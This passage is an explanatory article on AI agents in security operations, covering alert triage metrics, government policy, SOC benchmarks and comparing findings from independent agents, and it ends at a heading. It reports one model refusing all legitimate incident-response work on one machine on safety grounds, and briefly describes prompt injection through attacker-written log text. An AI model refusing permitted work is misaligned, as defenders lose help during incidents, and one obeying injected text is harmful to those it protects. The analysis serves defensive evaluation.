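# Using AI agents for cyber defence: comparing reports, simulating attack paths and reconstructing incidents

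## Background: AI agents in security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and handles security alerts. Its analysts distinguish real intrusions from harmless activity, stop the intrusions and help restore systems. In the past few years, researchers and security teams have begun giving parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, calling tools such as log searches and using the results to choose its next step. Teams use agents to investigate alerts, rehearse attacks in isolated copies of a network, and work out afterwards what an intruder did.

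### One alert, from first record to review

At a hypothetical mid-sized company, somebody signs in to an accounts clerk's account at 02:14 from a country where the company has no staff. The sign-in service records this, and the office network, file servers and cloud storage service record what the account does over the next hour. Security teams call these records telemetry. Nobody could read them all, so an engineer has written detection rules, which are fixed conditions that a program checks against the telemetry as it arrives. One rule covers any sign-in from a new country on a device the account has never used. The 02:14 record meets this condition, and an alert appears in the SOC's queue.

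An analyst now has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is a real threat and how urgent it is. The clerk might be on holiday with a new phone. The analyst checks the leave calendar, looks for failed logins before the successful one, and then rings the clerk, who is at home and was asleep at the time of the login. The threat is real, so the analyst investigates how the intruder got the password and what the account has touched since. In the logs, the analyst finds that at 02:31 the account opened a session on a file server that the clerk never uses. Analysts call this lateral movement, the spread of an intruder from one machine or account to others. They often label such steps with terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' tactics and techniques, so that different teams mean the same thing by the same term.

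Containment, which means any action that stops an intrusion spreading, usually starts before the investigation is complete. Here the analyst disables the clerk's account and cuts the file server off from the network. Both actions are reversible, because staff can undo them within a known time and with known disruption (the accounts department cannot open its shared files until the server is back). Wiping the server could not be undone if it held the only copy of some of the evidence. During recovery, staff issue new credentials, restore the server from clean backups, and check that it behaves normally before anyone reconnects it. Some weeks later the team reviews the incident and asks how the password leaked, and perhaps why somebody closed a similar alert the month before.

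Harmless alerts usually far outnumber real ones, which makes triage hard to score. Suppose 200 alerts arrive overnight and 10 of them belong to real intrusions. An agent marks 16 alerts as threats and is right about 8. Its precision, the share of reported items that are correct, is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Its recall, the share of true items that it reported, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all alerts judged correctly, is misleading here because the agent and a program that closed every alert unread would both get 190 of the 200 right, or 95%, though the program's recall would be zero. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what happens after the agent marks an alert. If an analyst checks all 16 marked alerts, the eight false alarms take up some of the analyst's time. If software isolates a machine for every marked alert, the false alarms leave eight people without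 their computers for the morning. The harm from the two missed intrusions depends on what the intruders manage to do.

### What an agent adds, and the errors it brings

SOCs automated some of this work with playbooks long before language models. A playbook is a script that an engineer writes for one type of alert. For the clerk's account, it might look up the source address in a list of known hostile addresses, fetch the last ten sign-ins, open a ticket, and disable the account if the address is on the list. An engineer can read a playbook and know what it will do every time, but it performs only the steps its author wrote. In this case, nobody had written a step about a file server that the clerk never uses.

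*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and describes a loop that these systems share, in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to choose the next. The agent keeps a memory of which hypotheses failed and which evidence supports a finding. Its tools largely determine which tasks it can take on, and they also limit the damage it can do. Given the 02:14 sign-in, an agent could search for the account's later activity, find the file server, and then look for other accounts that signed in to that server from the same address, without anyone having to foresee that last search.

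The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists such uses in the May edition of its guide *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. AI may correlate alerts, logs and forensic traces to explain an incident, reduce manual searching, and run several response playbooks in parallel when incidents coincide. A small team with five incidents on one night may benefit more from running playbooks in parallel than from a better investigation of any one incident.

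AI agents also make new kinds of errors. A badly written rule fails in the same way every time, and an engineer can find the faulty line. A language model can hallucinate, citing a log record that does not exist or misreading a real one, and it may report the mistake in the same fluent prose as a correct result. It is also open to prompt injection. Logs, emails and file names contain text written by outsiders, so an intruder who can write to a log can insert instructions that the agent may follow. Adding more agents helps less than expected, because agents that share a model, data, tool or prompt can all make the same mistake, which is known as common-mode error.

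The Australian guide warns of overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the people who read the output, yet one of its own illustrative scenarios shows how easily both could develop. In the scenario, a SOC platform triages alerts, and over time the organisation "builds confidence" in the platform's ability to suppress false positives. It does not describe how anyone would discover a real intrusion among the suppressed alerts. If nobody samples the alerts the platform closed, the SOC can measure precision but not recall, and its confidence grows whether or not the platform is suppressing real intrusions.

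Asking agents for findings instead of stories helps prevent several of these errors. A finding is one checkable claim about an incident, tied to the records that support it. An analyst can confirm "The account opened a session on the file server at 02:31" in a minute if the record is attached, but could take all day to confirm "The attacker moved through the network".

### How reports, simulations and timelines connect

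Suppose the SOC gives the clerk's alert and the same logs to two agents. The first reports that the intruder stole the password through a fake sign-in page. The second blames malicious software that had been on the clerk's laptop for a week. Both add that the intruder could have moved from the file server to the payroll database. The analysts break the two reports into findings and compare them. Both agents cite the 02:31 session, only the second cites a record from the laptop, and neither has any record of access to payroll.

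The payroll claim is about an attack path, the steps that take an intruder from a first foothold to a target. An attack graph is a diagram of the kinds of access an intruder could hold and the steps that lead from one to another. Agents may be good at proposing attack paths. In another of the Australian scenarios, a red team (staff who play the attacker to test defences) uses a model to look for ways to combine minor weaknesses. The model links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, some excessive permissions and a small software flaw into a route to wider access. The scenario gives the model "relatively broad permissions", which is hard to reconcile with the guide's advice elsewhere to deploy AI tools with minimal privileges. An agent that can read the whole network's weak points is a valuable target for an intruder.

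A proposed attack path may not work in practice. To test it, the team can build a copy of the relevant machines in a cyber range, an isolated network for practising or testing attack and defence, and have a simulated intruder try the path. If the intruder reaches the copied payroll database, the path is open, at least in the copy. The team can then remove a permission and repeat the attack to see whether the fix works.

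None of this shows whether the real intruder took that path, since many possible steps never happen. To find out, investigators return to the telemetry and write an incident timeline, an ordered account of the intrusion in which each event has a time, a source and a stated confidence. If the file server has no records for a forty-minute period, for example, the timeline should mark that period "unknown", however plausible the path looked in the range.

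People or programs can act on each of these results. A finding about the laptop leads to its isolation, which staff can reverse within the hour. A successful run in the range leads to a change of permissions across the company, which may break a process that nobody had remembered. A timeline that shows payroll data leaving the network leads to a letter to every employee, which the company cannot take back. Limits on what an agent may do alone have to reflect how much harm a mistaken action would do and how easily it could be undone. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to setting those limits.

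### From simulated networks to language models

The idea of software that defends a network by itself predates language-model agents. The main line of research used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. In a typical exercise, the program defends a simulated network over many thousands of rounds. It chooses from a few actions, such as inspecting, isolating or restoring a machine. It gains points while services keep running and loses points when the simulated attacker takes over a machine. The method's success in board games drew researchers to it, as did "gyms", simple training environments in a common format that made experiments easy to set up and share. Gyms for cyber security followed, and then a public competition, the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE).

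CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and The Alan Turing Institute reviewed this work in a joint 2023 report, based on literature reviews and 23 interviews. They found that researchers had put far more effort into detecting attacks than into acting against them. The defending programs handled fewer variables than the famous game-playing programs, although real networks are much messier than a Go board. The two institutes found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use anywhere. They said a trustworthy system would need, among other things, logs that let people audit its decisions, a way for operators to redirect or terminate it, and the ability to work in a network that differs from its training environment.

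Language models eased the last of these problems. A model that has read large amounts of code and technical text can make some sense of a log format or a ticket without first training for thousands of rounds in a replica of the network. But language-model agents are also less restricted in what they can do. A reinforcement-learning defender could only choose moves that its simulator offered, while a language-model agent with access to a command line can attempt almost anything the command line permits. So it is not very surprising that Nie and colleagues find plenty of agents that can act, but that firm limits on their authority and ways to audit their actions are still missing. Their review covered academic papers, and commercial products may have better controls. The missing controls are close to the ones that CSET had asked for three years earlier.

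### Official policy in late 2026

Governments have so far responded mostly with advice. On 12 August 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint edition of the Australian guide. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) presents it as a guide to using AI while managing its risks. The guide covers six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These roughly match the stages of handling the clerk's alert, with planning and prevention added beforehand.

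The May edition advises organisations to require human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Disabling the clerk's account might meet those conditions if the company had agreed to it beforehand. Restoring a server from backup would need human approval, which the guide recommends for system restoration and data rollback. The Australian agency also tells buyers to test tools in their own environment, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. The guide supports its advice with scenarios but doesn't measure how well such tools perform, so it is better evidence of what the four governments consider prudent than of what agents can do. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was offering interim recommendations on autonomous agents while it prepared formal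 guidance, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

The UK also wants to build agents that would defend networks on a national scale, through an NCSC programme called Cyber Shield. The director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, spoke of a blueprint on 27 May 2026. An NCSC blog post of 7 July, quoted in The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*, added detail. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would detect and contain intrusions. Automated scans of important UK internet addresses, starting with government and critical sectors, would show how exposed the country is. Automated repair is a later goal.

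The agents are to work "under the control and authority of their owners", as quoted in Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, and also to collaborate seamlessly across organisational boundaries. These two aims will be awkward to combine. If a bank's agent warns of an attack and a hospital's agent blocks a network address in response, the hospital's managers must have agreed to such blocks in advance, and someone must answer for the appointments lost if the warning was wrong. The NCSC seems well aware of this difficulty. In September its own Dave Chismon argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, and he quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offence poses technical problems and defence poses political ones.

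As of early November 2026, Cyber Shield has funding but is still a plan. In July, CPO Magazine's *Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* found no timeline or budget for it. By 26 October, Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported £60m for the project, including a £25m challenge fund for British companies. The article also noted that the Treasury's statement gave no deployment date and did not specify how far the tools would act without human oversight. The Budget that followed describes the £60m as paying for a "first phase", as Professional Security's *Budget comments* records, and sets aside another £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which agents go rogue. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page of the annual review published on 3 November, calls the project a programme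 "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says the programme will run for five years, with the NCSC providing the core platform and data and industry building the defensive tools.

Two related government pilots had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems by mid-October, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is useful, but finding flaws in one's own systems is a much safer job for an agent than containing a live intrusion in somebody else's.

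Practitioners have mostly objected that the plan should start with more basic problems. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that an agent cannot fix a vulnerability on a system that its owner does not know exists. Michael Jepson, who heads penetration testing at CybaVerse, made a similar point in teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, saying that organisations that suffer breaches today typically fail at basics such as passwords, access control and monitoring. Both men work for companies that sell security services, but the NCSC's own review partly supports them. According to techUK's summary, most successful attacks still exploit known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering. Agents could help with some of this, since the Australian guide includes finding forgotten machines and stale permissions among their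 uses. However, they would first need telemetry from those machines, and organisations with poor monitoring collect little of it.

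## Testing how well one agent investigates

Before a SOC relies on an agent, or compares its reports with another agent's, it needs to know how often the agent is right on cases with known answers. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, with very different results. In one test, an agent recognised 97.1% of real threats, while in another, the best language model found 3.8% of the malicious events. Most of the gap comes from differences between the tasks, so neither figure is a good guide to how an agent would do on a particular company's alerts.

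### Designing a fair test

Testers who stage an attack can check an agent's findings against a known answer, because they know every step the simulated intruder took. Closed cases from the SOC's own files are less reliable for this, since the original investigators may have missed things and an agent that found them would lose marks. For *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) drew 129 incident patterns from internal response records at Amazon Web Services (AWS), rebuilt similar cloud environments, and attacked them from a separate account. A program linked each attack step to the log records it had produced. Security engineers then added findings that take some inference and removed any that nobody could reasonably reach from the logs. A language model varied details such as names, regions and timing to turn the 129 patterns into 794 cases, and the engineers rejected about 15% of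 its variations.

Experts don't fully agree on an answer key, even for a staged attack. The SIR-Bench engineers' lists of findings that required real investigation overlapped by 81.3% on average, so if an agent misses a few expected findings, they may be ones that one of the engineers also left out.

The test needs harmless cases that look suspicious as well as attacks, because an agent that called everything a threat would get a perfect score on attacks alone. SIR-Bench has 319 of these harmless cases, including legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack and files that a company has deliberately made public. In each one, the evidence clearly shows that the activity is benign. The evidence in real alerts is often less clear, so a SOC building its own test could add some cases where the correct answer is that the logs don't contain enough evidence to decide.

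A correct verdict can also be a lucky guess, so the test should record what the agent did as well as what it concluded. Elastic, which sells software for monitoring and searching security logs, built an evaluation that does this. It plants a made-up intrusion in a live system and records every tool call each model makes, with the inputs and results. The supposed malware has the fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so a lookup returns the same answer every time. A model that correctly calls the file malicious without looking it up can score at most 6 out of 10. The graders see the tool-call records without the models' names. Elastic reports crashes and time-outs separately, because averaging them into the quality score would make an excellent but unreliable model look the same as a mediocre one.

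An agent would do well on Elastic's test simply by escalating everything, because all 21 requests concern one real intrusion. One request tells the agent not to escalate if the threat is benign, but the right response is still to escalate. That request catches an agent that gives up too easily.

### Judging an alert that has already fired

In SIR-Bench, AWS's own agent starts each case with an alert and decides whether it is a real threat. It missed 14 of 475 real threats, a recall of 97.1%. It raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases and correctly dismissed the other 73.4%. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of real threats and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, but those estimates come from SOC operations, not from analysts working through the same cases. The agent may also have raised more than 85 false alarms, because the paper's rates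 for its four attack categories imply about 100. That would lower the share of harmless cases dismissed to 69%.

The paper also combines the two rates into one score that gives recall much more weight, on the grounds that a missed intrusion does more harm than time wasted on a false alarm. The agent scores 0.94 and the analysts about 0.86. (The printed formula has two terms swapped, but the usual version reproduces these scores almost exactly.) An agent with the same recall that raised a false alarm on half of all harmless cases would still score 0.89, higher than the analysts. A SOC therefore could not tell from the combined score alone how many false alarms to expect.

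Precision also depends on the share of cases that are real threats. In SIR-Bench that share is about six in ten, and 461 of the 546 alerts that the agent marked as threats were real, a precision of 84%. In the overnight queue described earlier, only 10 of 200 alerts belong to real intrusions. With the same error rates, the agent would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 50 false alarms, for a precision of about 16%. That might still help a team whose analysts check every marked alert, since they would read about 60 alerts instead of 200, but it would be a poor basis for isolating machines automatically.

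Begimher and colleagues also tested whether the agent had investigated or had only reworded the alert, which they call "alert parroting". They counted a finding as novel if it was absent from the alert and took a tool call to discover. The agent made 5.67 novel findings per case. It usually reached the right verdict but covered only 41.9% of the novel findings the engineers expected. An agent like this may be good enough for triage but much less useful for working out which accounts an intruder touched.

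These depth figures may be unreliable. The paper gives 41.9% both for all attacks together and for the best of its four categories, but weighting the categories by size gives an overall figure of about 34%. It also lists more cases with at least five novel findings than with at least three, which is impossible. Finally, a program matched the agent's findings to the expected ones by the words they shared. Its matches agreed with human graders 91.3% of the time, but it might accept a finding with the wrong account name or hour, because nearly all its words could still match.

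The agent found only 18.0% of the expected novel findings in attacks that ran malicious files. This probably had little to do with the agent, because the test supplied records of calls to the cloud service but nothing from inside the machines, and a better model would have lacked the same evidence. A SOC should check which telemetry its test includes before it blames a poor score on the agent.

### Searching raw logs

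The accounts clerk's case began with an alert because an engineer had written a rule that covered it. When no rule triggers an alert, analysts have to search the logs for signs of an intruder, which is called threat hunting. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, tested how well language models can do this. They took recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection, shifted the times, disguised identifying names, and combined the procedures into simulated campaigns. In each campaign, the agent writes queries to search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, then submits the exact times of the events it considers malicious. It also gets a threat briefing and can make up to 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

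To pass, a model has to reach 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic. A tactic is one of the intruder's broad aims, such as stealing credentials or moving to other machines. The paper gives results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reaching 50% recall on 5 of 13 tactics, but it correctly flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average. The other four models didn't reach 50% on any tactic. Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, ran it on 11 models in all, and none passed. The 11 included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*.

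Press reports often gave the best result as 46%, far higher than 3.8%, but that figure is Claude Opus 4.6's average per tactic. In the same 11-model run, it found 4.49% of the events. The average counts every tactic equally, whether it leaves ten records or ten thousand, so a model can score fairly well and still miss most of the events. Security Today (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its best tactic.

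Finding only 4% of the events is a bigger problem for some SOC tasks than for others. An analyst may need just one correct record to learn that somebody has broken in. But every model effectively missed entire categories of attack, as Simbian acknowledged in its announcement, so a team that relied on such a search to plan a clean-up would leave parts of the intrusion in place.

Some models stopped searching before they had used all their queries because they concluded that the task was complete. A defender searching logs doesn't know how many malicious events there are and gets no signal when all of them have been found, whereas an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked. A test should therefore record why each run ended, because a model that stops too early needs a different fix from one that looks in the wrong places. More searching also costs more. Black Hat MEA reported an average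 cost per run of $17.98 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.19 for Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many events.

The benchmark's answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely shared format. A program that ran those rules on the logs should get close to full marks. So the benchmark tests whether a model can find, without the rules, events that the rules already describe. Most SOCs would run the rules first and give the agent the resulting alerts. The low scores are good evidence against relying on a model to search raw logs without ordinary detection tools, but weaker evidence about an agent that works with them.

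### Going beyond the alerts on a compromised machine

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines alerts with open search. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked ten of their own cloud machines and took a snapshot of each disk. An agent gets the snapshot, plus alerts and scan results from a security product, and has to report what happened and plan the repairs. Only 30% to 40% of the attack actions trigger alerts. The rest leave traces such as an altered configuration file, so an agent that only follows up the alerts will miss much of the intrusion.

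Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent can earn three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying the cause) and two for planning (choosing the right repair and making it complete). Wang and colleagues tested 23 models from eight families, and none achieved complete detection and remediation on any machine. The table gives the average scores of the newest model tested from each family.

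| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 43.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model was better at detection than at planning. The agents' plans often began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious process, but left out later ones, such as having staff replace the stolen passwords or checking that the company's own service still worked after the clean-up. A SOC would miss these omissions if it scored only the verdict.

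The agents did fairly well at finding malicious files, processes and network addresses, with an average detection score of 75.4%. They did worse, at 58.8%, on persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or a clean-up. These often produce no signal, and an agent has to search the whole machine for them. A conventional disk scanner, which many teams would otherwise use, scored only 2.1% on persistence. It scored 50.0% on detecting software vulnerabilities, which was better than four of the 23 models.

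Claude Opus 4.7's first place depends on how refusals are counted. On one machine, infected by a malicious software package, the model refused every attempt on safety grounds and wrote no report. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Scoring the refusal as zero would have lowered its detection average to 71.1% and moved it from first place to eighth. Either method is defensible for ranking models, but a SOC choosing an agent needs to see the refusals, because an agent that refuses to start work is no help during an incident.

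Language models graded the reports, and one of the three graders was Claude Opus 4.7 itself. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the models' grades, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.96, which reduces the concern about self-grading. A more serious limit is that an intruder had compromised all ten machines, so the test cannot measure how often an agent would report an intrusion that never happened.

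### Why the scores differ so much

An alert gives an agent a place and time to start looking and a reason to think there is something to find. In 2025, Simbian gave models 100 attack scenarios, and they scored between 61% and 67%, according to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark* (2025). Manufacturing Business Technology's *LLM Benchmark Offers SOC Teams Guidance* reports that each investigation began with a triggered alert. Newer models scored much lower on the company's harder test a year later. The two tests counted success differently, so the size of the drop means little, but its direction is consistent with searching raw logs being harder than following up an alert.

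A specific question also helps the agent. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents on 7,542 questions about 57 tables of security logs. Each question gives some background on an incident and asks for a particular fact related to it. The best model at the time earned a reward of 0.606. An agent that answers such questions well still needs someone to ask the right ones, which is often the hard part of a live investigation.

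The companies behind these tests also have an interest in the results. AWS tested its own agent and would benefit from a high score. Simbian sells software that works around a language model, so it benefits when language models do badly on their own. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's three authors. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, quotes him as saying that Simbian achieves 95% accuracy in customers' environments, but a program that closed every alert in the overnight queue would also be 95% accurate. Alibaba develops the Qwen models that did well in SecRespond. These interests don't make the results false, and outsiders can rerun SecRespond because its authors have published it. Begimher and colleagues said in April that they planned to release SIR-Bench.

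The models themselves are a smaller part of the explanation, though they are improving. In SecRespond, the Claude Opus series rose from 69.5% to 79.0% on detection over three releases, but Kimi K2.6 planned repairs less well than its predecessor. Developers have since released more capable models than any in these tests. A failing score from April 2026 therefore doesn't show what agents can do now, and is a reason to rerun the test before buying.

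### What context and workflow change

Blackard (2026), in *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS research paper on agents in forensic triage, observes that many AI tools can summarise an alert but investigations usually need more than a static summary. Elastic describes this problem in its own SOC in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*. At first, its agents had little more than the current alert to work from and gave the correct verdict about 60% of the time. The agents attached long summaries to each case, and analysts stopped reading them because checking a wrong summary took longer than triaging by hand.

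The company then raised the figure to 92% without switching models. It gave the agents the instructions its engineers had written for each detection rule, and information from the personnel system, such as whether an employee was new or about to leave. It also gave them the analysts' conclusions on cases triggered by the same rule in the previous 30 days. Ordinary database queries fetch most of this material, which is faster and cheaper than using an agent. One agent then compares the alert with past cases, a second investigates and reaches a verdict, and a third writes the summary.

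For the clerk's alert, the sign-in record alone cannot show whether the clerk is travelling, but the rule's instructions might have the agent check the leave calendar first.

The 92% comes from Elastic, a vendor testing its own system, and the method probably overstates the agents' accuracy. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason the analyst gives when closing the case. The analyst sees the agent's verdict first and can close the case with a single button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", so analysts may sometimes accept a verdict they would not have reached alone. The figure also combines misses with false alarms, so it does not show how many real threats the agents dismissed.

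A SOC could get a more reliable figure by having analysts judge a random sample of all alerts before they see the agent's verdicts, and by counting missed threats and false alarms separately. Real threats are rare, so the sample would need to include some staged attacks to give a useful estimate of recall.

An agent can also repeat mistakes from past cases. Elastic instructs the agent to treat analysts' earlier conclusions as the truth. At the clerk's company, somebody may have wrongly closed a similar alert the month before. An agent that read this conclusion would have a reason to close the new alert too, and if the analyst agreed, the next agent would find two precedents. Testers could plant a wrong conclusion like this in the case history and check whether the agent looks at the evidence again.

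SecRespond offers cleaner evidence that workflow matters, because its graders used fixed checkpoints rather than analysts' agreement with the agent. Wang and colleagues gave some models written routines for searching a machine and organising repairs, based on how an incident-response team works. The routines did not include the answers to the test cases. With these routines, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score on persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. These gains are larger than most gains from one model version to the next.

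However, the routines sometimes lowered detection scores. GLM-5.1's score fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues think that the intrusions on those machines left traces outside the categories the routines covered, and that the model stopped searching once it had finished the routines. A SOC that gives its agent a checklist should therefore test the agent on some intrusions that the checklist's author did not have in mind.

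## Comparing findings from independent agents

A badly chosen checklist or a wrong note in the case history can mislead an agent without anybody noticing. Giving the same case to another agent can help catch such errors. If both reach the same conclusion, analysts will trust it more, but how much more they should trust it depends on why the agents agree. The agents may have used different evidence, or they may be two copies of one model that misread the same log line.

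### Replication, division of labour and debate

People call several designs "multi-agent", and most of them don't provide a second opinion. In independent replication, each agent answers the whole question alone and doesn't see the other agents' answers until it has finished. In division of labour, each agent does one part of the job and passes on its result. Nie and colleagues define multi-agent designs this way in their survey. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own.

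*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides alert triage among several agents. One agent decides which kinds of investigation an alert needs, specialist agents gather evidence for each kind, and another agent writes the verdict. The system escalates an alert if any investigation warrants it. Compared with a single agent with the same tools, CORTEX raised the F1 score on alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) It used 5.7 times as many tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, and took 3.4 times as long.

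The specialists in CORTEX each do a different part of the investigation. On the clerk's alert, one might examine where the sign-in came from and another which files the account opened. If both call the activity suspicious, they have contributed two separate findings, and neither confirms the other. The specialists also worked from calibrated criteria, such as two sign-ins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time, so some of the gain may come from better instructions rather than the number of agents.

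*Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early security system that used debate, looks for employees who misuse their access. It gives two agents the same prompt, tools and underlying model, and has them exchange their reasoning until they agree or run out of rounds. On one of three datasets, the debate raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.1% and cut false positives from 6.9% to 3.7%. Removing the agents' tools lowered accuracy much more than removing the debate did, to 87.1%. The debate is useful if false alarms are a serious problem, but the agents' final agreement is not evidence that they are right, because the system keeps them talking until they agree.

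### Running the comparison

In the clerk's case, the SOC might ask two agents how the intruder got the password and what the account did after 02:14. Each agent gets the questions in the same words, in a separate session, without the other's notes. The agents also don't share a case history, because both could pick up the same wrong conclusion from it.

The team then makes the two investigations as different as it can. Agent A runs on one developer's model, starts from the alert, and works forwards through the sign-in, email and file-server records. Agent B runs on another developer's model, starts at the file server, and works backwards through the same records and the laptop's. The extra data source probably matters more than the change of model, since no model can find an event that isn't in its logs.

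When an agent finishes, a program saves its report, with the time, where no agent can edit it. Nobody may show one agent the other's work before then. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for saving reports this way. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents judge 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They tested five ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In one design, the agent reviewed its own verdict in the same session. It changed 95 verdicts, 16 that had been wrong and 79 that had been right, and in 74 of those changes it had found no new record. In another design, the agent wrote itself checking questions and answered them, which corrected 25 verdicts and spoiled 132. With the original report saved, an analyst can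 see that a verdict changed and ask which record led to the change.

Next, the team breaks both reports into findings with the same fields: claim, time, host, evidence and confidence. A program can first pair findings that cite the same record, then those with the same host and a similar time. A person should check the rest, since two agents may describe one event differently or two events in nearly the same words. The comparison for the clerk's case might look like this.

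| Claim | Time | Host | Agent A: evidence, confidence | Agent B: evidence, confidence | After reading the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account opened a session | 02:31 | File server | Session record, high | Same record, high | Correct |
| The account copied 40 files | A: 02:44; B: 01:44 | File server | Copy record, high | Same record, high | Correct at 02:44; B misread the time zone |
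| The clerk entered the password on a fake sign-in page | The previous afternoon | Laptop | Email containing a link, medium | No finding | The email arrived, but the web log shows no visit to the page |
| A password-stealing program ran | A week earlier | Laptop | No finding; A had no laptop records | Program record, high | Correct |
| The account reached payroll | Unknown | Payroll database | None, low | None, low | No support |

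Both agents cite the same session record, so their agreement only checks how they read it. If the server's log were wrong, both agents would be wrong too. Their agreement about payroll is not evidence without a record to support it.

A vote on the password would be tied at one each, so an analyst has to check the records. The web log covers the whole afternoon and shows no visit to the fake page, while the laptop's record shows the program running. That favours agent B's explanation but doesn't prove that the program stole this particular password, so the final finding should be only that the program ran a week before the sign-in. If the web log had a gap that afternoon, the analyst would have to leave both explanations open.

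Searches that find nothing need their own entry, stating which host and hours the agent searched. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One design, in which the agent chose each search after seeing the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Two agents that make this mistake will agree that nothing happened, and an analyst can't tell from their verdicts that neither looked in the right place.

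### What agreement is worth

A hypothetical example shows the value of a second verdict. Of 20,000 alerts, 200 (1%) are real threats and 19,800 are harmless. An agent correctly flags 90% of the threats, or 180, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless alerts, or 1,980. An alert it flags therefore has a 180 in 2,160 chance, or about 8%, of being a real threat.

A second agent with the same error rates now judges the same alerts. The two agents are independent if, among real threats and among false alarms, one agent's verdict doesn't change the probability of the other's. If they are independent, the second agent flags 90% of the 180 threats that the first one caught, or 162, and 10% of the first one's 1,980 false alarms, or 198. When both agents flag an alert, the chance that it is a real threat is 162 in 360, or 45%.

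Suppose instead that the agents always give the same verdict on half of the real threats and half of the harmless alerts, perhaps because they share a model or a misleading case note. Both agents then flag 90 of the 100 real threats in the shared half and 81 of the 100 in the other half, for a total of 171. They also both flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless alerts in the shared half and 99 of the 9,900 in the other half, for a total of 1,089. When both agents flag an alert, the chance that it is a real threat is now 171 in 1,260, or about 14%.

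| Verdicts on 20,000 alerts | Real threats | Harmless alerts | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One positive | 180 | 1,980 | 8% |
| Two positives, independent agents | 162 | 198 | 45% |
| Two positives, one shared verdict in half of cases | 171 | 1,089 | 14% |

The harm from shared verdicts comes mostly from repeated false alarms, because harmless alerts are so common. If the agents shared a verdict in even 10% of cases, two positives would mean about a 30% chance of a real threat, compared with 45% if the agents were independent. Shared verdicts also lead to more missed threats. Two independent agents would both miss 2 of the 200 threats, but agents that shared verdicts in half of cases would both miss 11.

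### How often models make the same mistake

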